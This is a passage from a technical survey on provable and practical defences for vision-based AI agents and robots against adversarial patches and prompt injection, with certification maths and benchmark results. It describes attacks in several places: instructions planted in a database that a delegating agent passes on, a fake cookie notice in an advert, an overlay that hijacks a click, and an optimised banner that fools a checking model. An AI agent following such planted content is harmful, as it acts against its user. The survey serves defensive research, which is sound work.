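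The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) tries masks all over the image. If masks start every $s$ pixels and the patch is at most $w$ pixels wide, at least one mask of width $w + s - 1$ will cover the patch wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, each mask in a 6 × 6 grid must be 64 pixels wide.

The classifier first labels the image 36 times, with one mask each time. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer. If they don't, the defence takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every possible second mask in turn. It accepts the minority label if the classifier gives that same label under all the second masks. If no minority label passes this test, the defence returns the majority label.

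Xiang and colleagues proved that this procedure always returns the right label if the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. At least one first mask hides the patch and produces the right label, so the first-round labels can't all be the same wrong one. A wrong minority label always fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it passes the second round, because the first mask that hides the patch leaves a clean picture that the classifier labels correctly under every second mask. Checking the condition takes up to 666 model calls per image.

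On ImageNet, the defence lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photos from 84.8% to 83.9%. The share of photos with a certificate depended on what the attacker could do.

| What the attacker controls | Correct and certified |
|---|---|
| One square, 2% of the image | 62.1% |
| One square, 8% of the image | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% of the image | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
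| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two rows come from a sample of 500 photos. In every row, the defender must know the largest patch to expect. The malicious patches that Aichberger and colleagues placed on a desktop filled about a seventh of the screen, which falls between the patch sizes in the second and third rows.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation required or certify a larger share of images. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to features inside the network, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) retrains the classifier for use with masks. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, that the system will detect any patch that changes its answer. For patches covering 2% of the image, it certifies 70.1% or 73.6% of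 ImageNet photos, depending on the classifier. But an attacker could block the work of an agent that stops at every alarm.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure of 75.5% for a 2% patch with only one round of masks. Its theorems prove that at least $k$ masks cover the patch, but not that its voting rule then picks the right label, so the 75.5% should not count as proved. If the labels disagree, the rule picks a label that appears exactly $k$ times, or else the majority label. An attacker who controls the other masked copies could let one of them show the right label, so that it appears $k+1$ times, and make all the rest agree on a wrong label, which would then win.

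### Certifying an image that may already be altered

PatchCleanser's check starts from an unaltered image with a known label, but an agent receives an image that may already be altered, without its correct label. An alternative is to check whether the model's current answer stays the same under every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that this check fails after every successful attack on a certified image, because the mask that hides the patch brings back the original answer, which differs from the current one. The defence may still recover the right label, but it can't certify it.

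Their method uses up to four masks at once. If an image appears to contain a patch, the method looks for one mask under which the answer stays the same whichever three masks are added. Finding one proves that the system gives the same answer for every image that differs from the received one by a single patch. The original image is one of these, so the system would have given the same answer without the attack.

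Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photos with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. Where the attack changed the undefended model's label, their defence recovered and certified the right one in 35.1% of cases, and in 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. *PatchCURE* certified none at either size. On unaltered photos, Zhou and colleagues' defence was 81.3% accurate, about ten percentage points higher than a smoothing-based defence against patches. The guarantee assumes that the image contains at most one patch, so it would not cover a web page with several of the attacker's listings.

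These patch certificates are for photo classifiers, and screenshots are likely to be harder. A dog is usually still recognisable with two parts of the picture covered, but a mask can hide an entire button or price. The agent's answer would then change without any attack, so the certificate would fail. Delattre and colleagues saw a similar problem with an earlier method that randomly removes parts of the image and text. With half of each removed, the average probability of the "unsafe" label fell from 100% to 12%, and the method could not certify any of the 100 memes.

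Smaller masks would hide less of the image, but the defender would need more of them. Using 144 masks instead of 36 would let each one shrink from 64 to 48 pixels wide, but a PatchCleanser certificate would then take 10,440 model calls instead of 666. A mask must also be at least as large as the patch it covers, so if the attacker controls a whole product photo, the agent has to choose without seeing that photo.

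## Why is a whole task harder to certify than one answer?

An agent that orders a chair may look at dozens of screens, and each of its actions affects what the next screen shows. A certificate for the whole task has to cover every sequence of screens an attacker could cause. Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for simple video games and, in 2026, a narrower one for robot arms under patch attacks. No published proof appears to cover a complete task by a computer-use agent.

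### What should the proof guarantee?

The strictest option is to prove that the agent writes the same text with and without the attack, but this would forbid harmless rewording. Proving that it takes the same action is more useful, but can still be too strict. If a "Place order" button is 100 pixels wide and 40 pixels high, a click on any of its 4,000 pixels places the same order, so the agent doesn't need to click the same pixel each time.

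An unchanged click can also become unsafe if the screen changes before it lands. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average delay of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the agent saw an ordinary checkout page and chose the right position for the "Place Order" button. One second after the screenshot, a hidden window appeared over the button, in some trials with the label "Confirm Transfer $9,999". The click landed on that window in all 45 trials. The attacker needed a program already running on the user's computer, which is more access than a seller has. A certificate that the screenshot leads to that click would have been valid in every trial but would not have prevented the attack.

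A proof about the final state of the computer avoids both problems, since it doesn't matter where the agent clicked if the right chair arrives. But the final state may not show what the agent did to reach it. *SINGED* (2026) describes runs of one document task that produced identical outputs, although some had executed a counterfeit source and others had picked a harmless one. The property may therefore need to cover the agent's actions as well, for example by requiring that it never emails a file from a private folder. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) expresses multi-step rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and checks recorded runs against them. This can find violations in those runs, but it proves nothing about other runs.

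Someone also has to decide which final states are acceptable. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges that all its certificates depend on the judgement of learned models or people.

The last option is to give each run a score, called a reward, and prove that an attack can't lower it by more than a certain amount. This allows harmless detours, but an average reward can hide a rare disaster. If a successful run scores 1 and any failure scores 0, an agent that empties the user's bank account in 1% of runs can still average 0.99.

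### The arithmetic of 50 steps

Suppose a developer wants to certify every action in a 50-step task with randomised smoothing. With the same targets as in the single-image example, one step takes at least 688 model calls, so the whole task needs

$$50 \times 688 = 34{,}400$$

calls. With 1,000 copies per step, at the speed Seferis and colleagues measured, 50 steps would take about 32 minutes, compared with 80 seconds without certification.

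Each certificate also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling. Over 50 steps, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep that chance to 0.1%, the developer would have to allow only 0.002% per step. That takes 1,077 calls per step, or 53,850 for the task, so the extra confidence requires fairly few additional calls.

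Coverage is a much bigger problem. If the developer can certify any given step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of certifying all 50 is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

To certify half of all tasks, the developer would have to certify about 98.6% of steps. This figure assumes that steps are independent, but real steps are not. The developer could certify as many as 90% of tasks if the uncertifiable steps were all concentrated in the same few tasks, and none if they were spread evenly across tasks.

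A step needs no certificate if the attacker controls nothing on the screen and the attack hasn't already affected the agent's memory. If the attacker's photo appears on only five of the 50 screens, the chance of certifying the task rises to about 59%. But the developer would need a reliable way to tell which screens contain the photo.

### Why single-image proofs don't chain

If every action has a certificate, the certificates together cover the whole task. The first action stays the same, so the second screen is the same as it would have been without the attack, except for the attacker's next change. The second certificate covers that change, and the same reasoning applies to each later action. But if one action is uncertified, the agent may open a different page, and the certificates for the screens it would otherwise have seen no longer apply.

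An attack can affect later steps without changing the current click, because many agents save their own explanations and read them again at the next step. An altered photo might leave the click on element 21 unchanged but cause the agent to add "this seller is verified" to its explanation. A certificate for the click doesn't cover that sentence, which could influence a purchase ten steps later. The developer would have to certify everything the agent saves, or stop it from saving free text.

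The standard smoothing proof assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbation before the random noise is drawn, so the attack only shifts the cloud of noisy images. This assumption can fail in a task with several steps, because noise at the first step can affect the first action, and the attacker can see that action before choosing the second perturbation. The second perturbation then depends on the earlier noise, so the combined cloud over both steps may be stretched or bent as well as shifted. An attacker can react this way through a web page that runs their code, but not through a product photo.

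### Guarantees for a whole game

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a proof that works against attackers who react. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation and acts on that single noisy copy. The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole game, which limits the perturbations $\epsilon_t$ at all steps together:

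$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

Let $p$ be the probability of some outcome, such as winning, when there is noise but no attack. Under any attack within the budget, the probability is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is the same formula as for a single image. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an attacker who reacts gains nothing over one who spends the entire budget on one value of the first observation. The worst case is a game in which that first mistake decides everything.

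The outcome can be any yes-or-no fact about the whole run, so a developer could choose "no money left the account" and avoid the problem of averages. If this holds in 99% of noisy runs with $\sigma = 0.25$, it would still hold in at least 91% of runs under an attack with a total budget of 0.25. But spread over 50 screens of 224 × 224 pixels, that budget allows a change of only about 0.02 brightness levels per colour value. Changing every value on all 50 screens by 16 levels (16/255) would need a budget of about 172.

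Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving a car out of a valley (Mountain Car), and the Atari games Freeway and Pong. They estimated the rewards from 10,000 games per setting. In Cartpole and a one-point version of Pong, the average reward guaranteed under any attack was higher than the reward undefended agents received under one particular attack.

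The guarantee became useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The formula assumes that an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, but each round of Pong starts almost from scratch. An attacker therefore needs a larger budget to cover many rounds, while the agent can tolerate no more noise than before. The formula would be less pessimistic for a shopping task, where one wrong purchase can decide the result.

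*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, also from 2021) offers several kinds of guarantee for agents that estimate the future reward of each possible action and choose the action with the highest estimate. In this setting, the attacker has a separate budget $\varepsilon$ at every step.

| Method | What it bounds | Can the attacker react? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Average reward, or the chance of an outcome | Yes | Weak for long tasks |
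| CROP, single actions | Change needed to alter one action | Yes | Doesn't bound the total reward |
| CROP, whole games | Average or percentile of total reward | No | Says nothing above a certain budget |
| CROP, search | Lowest total reward from one starting state | Yes | Needs a deterministic environment and may take exponential time |

For a single action, CROP averages the estimated rewards over many noisy copies and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If $q_1$ is the result for the best action and $q_2$ for the runner-up, no perturbation shorter than

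$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

can change the choice. When two actions are almost equally good, $r$ is close to zero, although swapping them would do no harm. This is the problem of the 4,000 equivalent clicks in another form.

The method for whole games bounds percentiles of the total reward. With $H$ steps, the reward at percentile $p$ under attack is at least the reward at percentile

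$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

without one. For a game of 500 steps and a budget of one tenth of $\sigma$ per step, the guaranteed median is the score that about 99% of noisy games exceed. Wu and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover attackers who react. Policy smoothing gives the same formula for such attackers if $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, so the weakness seems to lie in the proof and not in the bound.

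CROP's bound on the average reward depends on the gap between the lowest and highest possible totals. Giving disasters a large negative reward to make the average reflect them would widen that gap and loosen the bound. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later bounded the average total reward directly through optimisation.

CROP's search method finds the actions an attacker could cause at each step, follows every resulting path, and reports the lowest total reward. With three possible actions at each of 50 steps, there could be about $7 \times 10^{23}$ paths. Confidence in the result also falls as more states are open to attack. If there are 50 such states and each is certified with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole result is only about 8%.

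Wu and colleagues tested CROP on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a driving simulation called Highway. In Freeway, the search bound often matched the score that agents achieved under a real attack, and in those cases no proof could have guaranteed a higher score. In Pong, the search gave a useful guarantee only for a small range of budgets.

### A certificate for robot arms

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, extended the idea of covering up a patch to VLA models. The attacker may put anything inside one square region of each camera image, up to a fixed size, and may move it between steps. At each step the defence covers part of the image with a first mask $i$ and records the model's movements $A_i$. It then adds every possible second mask $j$ and checks that the new movements $A_{i,j}$ are close enough:

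$$d(A_{i,j}, A_i) \le \tau\, Q_{i,j} \quad \text{for every } j$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two sets of movements, and $Q_{i,j}$ is a high but normal difference for that pair of masks in runs without an attack. The multiplier $\tau$ is the same for all pairs. If a first mask passes all the checks, the robot carries out $A_i$. At least one second mask hides the whole patch, so $A_i$ must be close to movements that the patch's pixels could not have influenced. If this holds at every step, the run receives a certificate.

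Lu and colleagues tested four models in the LIBERO simulator with printed-style patches and with altered textures on objects. These are averages over its four sets of tasks:

| Model | Patch: task done | Patch: done and certified | Texture: task done | Texture: done and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
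| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

On a real robot arm running π0.5, a patch cut the success rate from nine in ten attempts to four in ten. The defence raised it to six in ten, and three of those six were certified.

The certificate guarantees less than these figures may suggest. It proves that the robot's movements stay within a tolerance. This guarantees success only if every run within that tolerance would succeed, which Lu and colleagues assume. However, small errors within the tolerance could add up or spoil a delicate grasp. The certified share also depends on the attacks used in the test. No patch within the size limit can push a certified movement beyond the tolerance, but an untested patch might make more checks fail, and when a check fails, the robot falls back on an uncertified movement. A patch may also appear larger than the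 size limit as the wrist camera moves closer to it.

The checks also take a lot of computation. With an 8 × 8 grid of masks, one of the settings Lu and colleagues tried, each decision takes at least 66 model calls and up to 4,161. The tolerance in their main tests is also fairly strict, set so that at least half of the runs without an attack should pass. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but prove less about each.

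*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) verifies only a small part of the robot's controller. A large model reduces the camera image and the instruction to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines that list with readings from distance or position sensors and chooses the action. The small network must avoid collisions or boundaries whatever numbers the large model sends, so an altered camera image can't break the guarantee by misleading the large model.

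Corsi and colleagues tested a navigation system that pairs SmolVLA, a small VLA model, with an even smaller network, and certified 91.2% of the smaller network's possible inputs. The method is partly statistical, giving 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. For the other inputs, a separate safety check replaces unsafe actions. A real robot using a different controller had no collisions in 18 runs with this check and a 27.8% collision rate without it. The proof covers only what the sensors measure, so an altered sign could still send the robot to the wrong room without hitting anything.

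*Pre-VLA* (2026) calls its method "runtime verification", but it trains a network to predict whether a movement is safe. That prediction isn't a proof, and an attacker might fool the network too.

The closest result for computer-use agents is a statistical guarantee. *CORA* (2026) estimates the risk of each action a phone agent proposes and sets a threshold that keeps the rate of harmful actions below a chosen target. The guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker who designs an unusual screen can violate that assumption, so the guarantee helps control ordinary mistakes but is not a worst-case certificate.

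### What would a certificate for a computer-use agent need?

A proof needs an exact description of what the attacker may change, and a pixel budget doesn't capture how real screens vary. Pages load slowly, move their contents around and show pop-ups. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests agents under visual, temporal, behavioural and logical disturbances. The visual ones alone lowered the success rate of Claude's computer-use agent by 6.6% and that of the Browser-Use agent by 41.4%, relative to their normal rates. Nobody has a formula that covers all such changes. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) handles a similar difficulty with cameras by replacing the camera with a learned model that turns the system's state into an image. The resulting proof applies to the real camera only as far as the model matches it.

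A good partial result would be a certificate that holds for any content in one product photo at a known position. The defender can get that position from the browser, so they wouldn't need to try masks all over the screen. If the agent made its decision with the photo covered, the photo's pixels couldn't affect that step. Researchers could measure how many everyday tasks an agent can finish this way, and attempt the harder proofs only for tasks that depend on appearance.

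Text makes the problem harder. The joint certificate by Delattre and colleagues covers only about three added tokens, while a web agent may read thousands at each step. A realistic next goal might be to certify a single decision before a payment, when the attacker can change only a short product title and one photo.

Tools and websites can also change after the developer has finished the proof. Policy smoothing assumes that the attacker can alter what the agent sees, but not what a button does. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It specifies in advance how outsiders might add tools to an agent's list, then estimates how often the agent still chooses correctly. In two of its settings, the upper bound on the rate of correct choices fell to about 20%. An upper bound can prove that an agent is unreliable, but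 not that it is safe. A high lower bound for a stated collection of tools would be more useful to a buyer, although it wouldn't cover tools outside that collection.

Finally, most of these certificates apply to one set of weights. When a vendor updates the model, the developer has to measure its behaviour under noise again. For policy smoothing with 10,000 runs of 50 steps, this takes 500,000 model calls. Users may not know that the weights have changed. A vendor could help by tying each certificate to a fixed model version and keeping that version available.

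With Corsi and colleagues' design, a developer could replace the large model without repeating the proof, as long as the small network and the format of the list of numbers it receives stay the same. The proof would still hold because it covers every list the large model could send. If the update required retraining the small network too, verifying it again would be manageable, since verification took about 45 minutes for the SmolVLA version.

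## Can the software around the model limit the damage?

Developers of computer-use agents can assume, as Corsi and colleagues do, that an image might make the model output anything, and build software around the model that limits what it can do. This can work well when the agent tries something its user never asked for, such as copying a private key. It works badly when the agent buys the wrong chair, because the user did ask it to buy a chair.

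### Writing the plan before looking

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides an agent between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model reads only the user's request and a description of the available tools, then writes a short program. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, it passes that content to a "quarantined" model, which cannot use tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable that the planning model never reads. A command hidden in an email can therefore distort a summary of that email but cannot add a step to the program, a property called control-flow integrity.

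An attacker might still change a value that the program uses, such as the address for an email, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against rules before every tool call. For example, a rule can stop the agent from sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of text-based agent tasks, with comparable task performance.

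The protection can fail when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, without any extra rules about data. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

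Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0% with separate channels. The benchmark probably contains few attacks aimed at the gap between agents, so the 0.2% may understate the danger from an attacker who exploits that gap. Such an attack could start with an altered image, because an attacker with the quarantined model's weights could use one to make that model write the instruction.

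### Planning for an unseen screen

A tool such as "send email" has a fixed meaning, but a click at a given position might log the user in or delete a file, depending on the screen. This makes it hard to write CaMeL's data rules for clicks, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* leaves them out. The planner also has to prepare for screens it will never see. Its plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. At each branch, a VLM describes the screen, another model call checks the description against a prediction such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the yes-or-no result determines what the agent does next.

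This isolation greatly reduced performance in OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks without isolation. With isolation, it completed 31 of those (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% is therefore relevant only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. It also doesn't account for the damage from failed attempts, which might include a sent email or a deleted file. The loss compared with normal use may be larger, because the researchers limited the unprotected agent to 15 steps. With that limit, it completed 37.7% of all tasks, compared with the published 58.1% with 50 steps.

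The small model UI-TARS lost less performance with isolation, probably because a stronger model wrote the plans. It completed 60 of 339 tasks by itself and 51 on the first attempt with isolation. Isolation also used 1.88 times as many tokens. Fides, a similar design, has the planner choose one action at a time but still hides the screen's contents from it. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS could do by itself, Fides completed 33.3% on the first attempt, compared with 41.7% for CaMeL. Fides also used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

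Better planners should reduce these losses, but they can't help when the steps are in untrusted content. If a user asks an agent to follow the checklist in an email, nobody can write the full plan before a model has read the email.

Attackers can also steer the agent into a branch of its plan that suits them. Most plans for web tasks include a step to close any cookie notice. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advert, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Checking the page's code stopped this with simple image adverts but failed with adverts written in HTML5, which let the attacker change the code too. The optimised banner that made UI-TARS click on a prescription drug also got past a second VLM that checked the answer, even when the checker was strict enough to raise many false alarms.

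Control-flow integrity still restricts the attacker to actions already in the plan. A cookie step is easy to exploit because it appears in many plans. Diverting a bank transfer would require several false readings that fit one particular plan.

### Blocking a hijacked terminal

Permissions can stop harmful actions even when the agent has no fixed plan. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a rule against opening a terminal would have stopped all 122 attacks that had a real effect, but it would also have stopped the user's own tasks.

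A more useful rule would restrict what commands can do. The operating system could let the agent write only to the folder for its current task and deny it access to private keys and system settings. That would stop the agent from copying the user's key or deleting course notes, but still let it write the harmless files the user wants. The operating system has to enforce the rule, because a patch that controls the model's output can also make the model ignore a rule in its prompt.

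Developers can also run the agent on a separate virtual machine that holds only the files it needs. The user's private key then isn't there to copy, and restoring an earlier version of the machine undoes deletions and changed settings. Restoring it can't retrieve data the agent has already sent out, so developers must also restrict which internet addresses the machine can reach.

A browser agent is harder to isolate because it often needs the user's logged-in accounts. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data (the same-origin policy), but an agent can read one site and type what it found into another. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes an attack that stole data this way through ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The researchers found that the conditions for the same attack existed in Google's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's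 browser agents, if a prompt injection succeeded.

Chrome's design lists the sites each task needs. Parker describes one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that never sees web content decides which sites to add. In the full design, the agent doesn't receive embedded content from unlisted sites, which would keep out many altered adverts, but the first version used only the list of sites where the agent may act. Neither version would remove a seller's altered photo from a shop the user wants to visit.

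### Buying the wrong colour

Suppose a user asks for a red office chair, and an altered photo makes a blue one look red to the agent. The table compares how the main designs would probably handle this case and the stolen key.

| Design | Agent tries to copy a private key | Agent mistakes a blue chair for a red one |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Blocked, unless the plan already includes it | Not blocked, because choosing a chair is in the plan |
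| Permission rules | Blocked if the key is off limits | Not blocked, though a spending limit caps the loss |
| Separate machine | No key to copy | Not blocked, because the order goes to a real shop |
| Verifier that sees only the request and the action | Probably blocked | Probably approved, because buying a chair fits the request |
| User confirmation | Blocked if the user understands the command | Blocked if the user sees the photo and notices the colour |

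CaMeL's data tracking could show that the choice of chair depended on untrusted content. But so does every other choice from a shop's website, and a rule against such purchases would make the agent useless for shopping.

User confirmation is the most promising of these defences in the chair example, because a faint perturbation that fools a model rarely changes the colour a person sees. The software should show the photo and listing directly from the page, because a user who sees only the agent's summary will read "red office chair" and approve. Even with the photo, the user checks only the chosen item and may not discover that the agent passed over a better one.

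According to Parker, Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. The check for sensitive sites follows a fixed rule, so an altered image can't stop the agent from asking. Recognising a purchase on an unfamiliar page is harder, and a mistake there could let an order go through without the agent asking the user.

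Asking for confirmation too often would make it less effective. A user who gives an agent ten 50-step tasks a day would face 500 questions if the agent asked before every action, but only ten if it asked once per task. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions will probably stop reading the questions. Anthropic offers an "auto mode" that uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions. A classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but it may also approve the wrong chair.

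### Limits on a robot's movements

A robot's controller can enforce limits on speed, force and position without using the learned model. It slows any movement that is too fast and refuses any that would take the arm outside a permitted area. The arm can't stop instantly, so the controller must brake before the arm reaches the boundary. If the arm approaches at its maximum speed $v$, the controller takes time $t$ to react, and the brakes slow the arm at rate $a$, the arm travels

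$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the distance is about 4 cm at 0.25 m/s and 35 cm at 1 m/s. If the controller always starts braking at least that far from the boundary, the arm stays inside whatever the camera image makes the model do.

A force limit stops the arm when it pushes too hard, but only after contact, so the speed limit also matters for collisions. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, so 5 kg of moving parts carry about 0.16 joules at 0.25 m/s and 2.5 joules at 1 m/s.

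These guarantees depend on accurate position and force sensors, working brakes and a controller the attacker can't change. If the controller uses a camera to decide whether a person is nearby, an altered image might fool it too. The safe limits also depend on what the arm is holding, since a slow movement with a knife can still injure someone.

Motion limits do little to ensure that the robot does the right task. An arm can put the wrong medicine in a tray while moving slowly and gently. A speed limit probably wouldn't have stopped Ye and colleagues' attack, or the one Han and colleagues used to freeze an arm.

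### What developers report about their own agents

The table shows prompt injection results for Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests). "Safeguards" means detectors that look for injected instructions and, for browser use, the full auto mode.

| Test | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, off / on |
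|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 / 2 |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% | 10 / 0 |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 / 18 |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 / 36 |

The attacker had ten attempts at each browser scenario and 200 at each scenario in the other tests. Other filters sometimes passed a request to an older Claude model, and these requests accounted for all the successful attacks in the last row and most of those in the browser test.

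These figures depend heavily on the attacker. In the coding tests, a stronger version of the same automated attacker succeeded six times as often, and the card reports no equivalent test for computer use. In the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks developed against an older model, so they were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. Even for attacks like these, zero successes in 110 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios ($1 - 0.05^{1/110}$, with 95% confidence).

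Still, the models seem to have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through the screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The closest figure for Fable 5.1 is 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%, though the tests may have differed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test reported.

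Fable 5.1's card also includes a comparison in which the security company Gray Swan tested models with 1,804 attacks from public contests. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 4.1% when it used a computer through the screen. The overall figure was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models. The Claude models ran without their special injection safeguards but with Anthropic's other filters, and the other models may have had safeguards of their own, so the conditions were not quite equal.

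Google runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and tracks how often they succeed, but Parker's post gives no figures. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The same article reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In the later 110-scenario test, attacks on Opus 5 worked in seven scenarios with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

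Neither Parker's post nor the description of the injection tests in Fable 5.1's card mentions gradient-optimised images. Some of Anthropic's browser attacks reached the model through screenshots, but the card defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in content, and its detectors look for content that resembles one. A photo altered so that the model sees a blue chair as red contains no instruction, so a 0% attack success rate in these tests is almost no evidence that the model would resist it.
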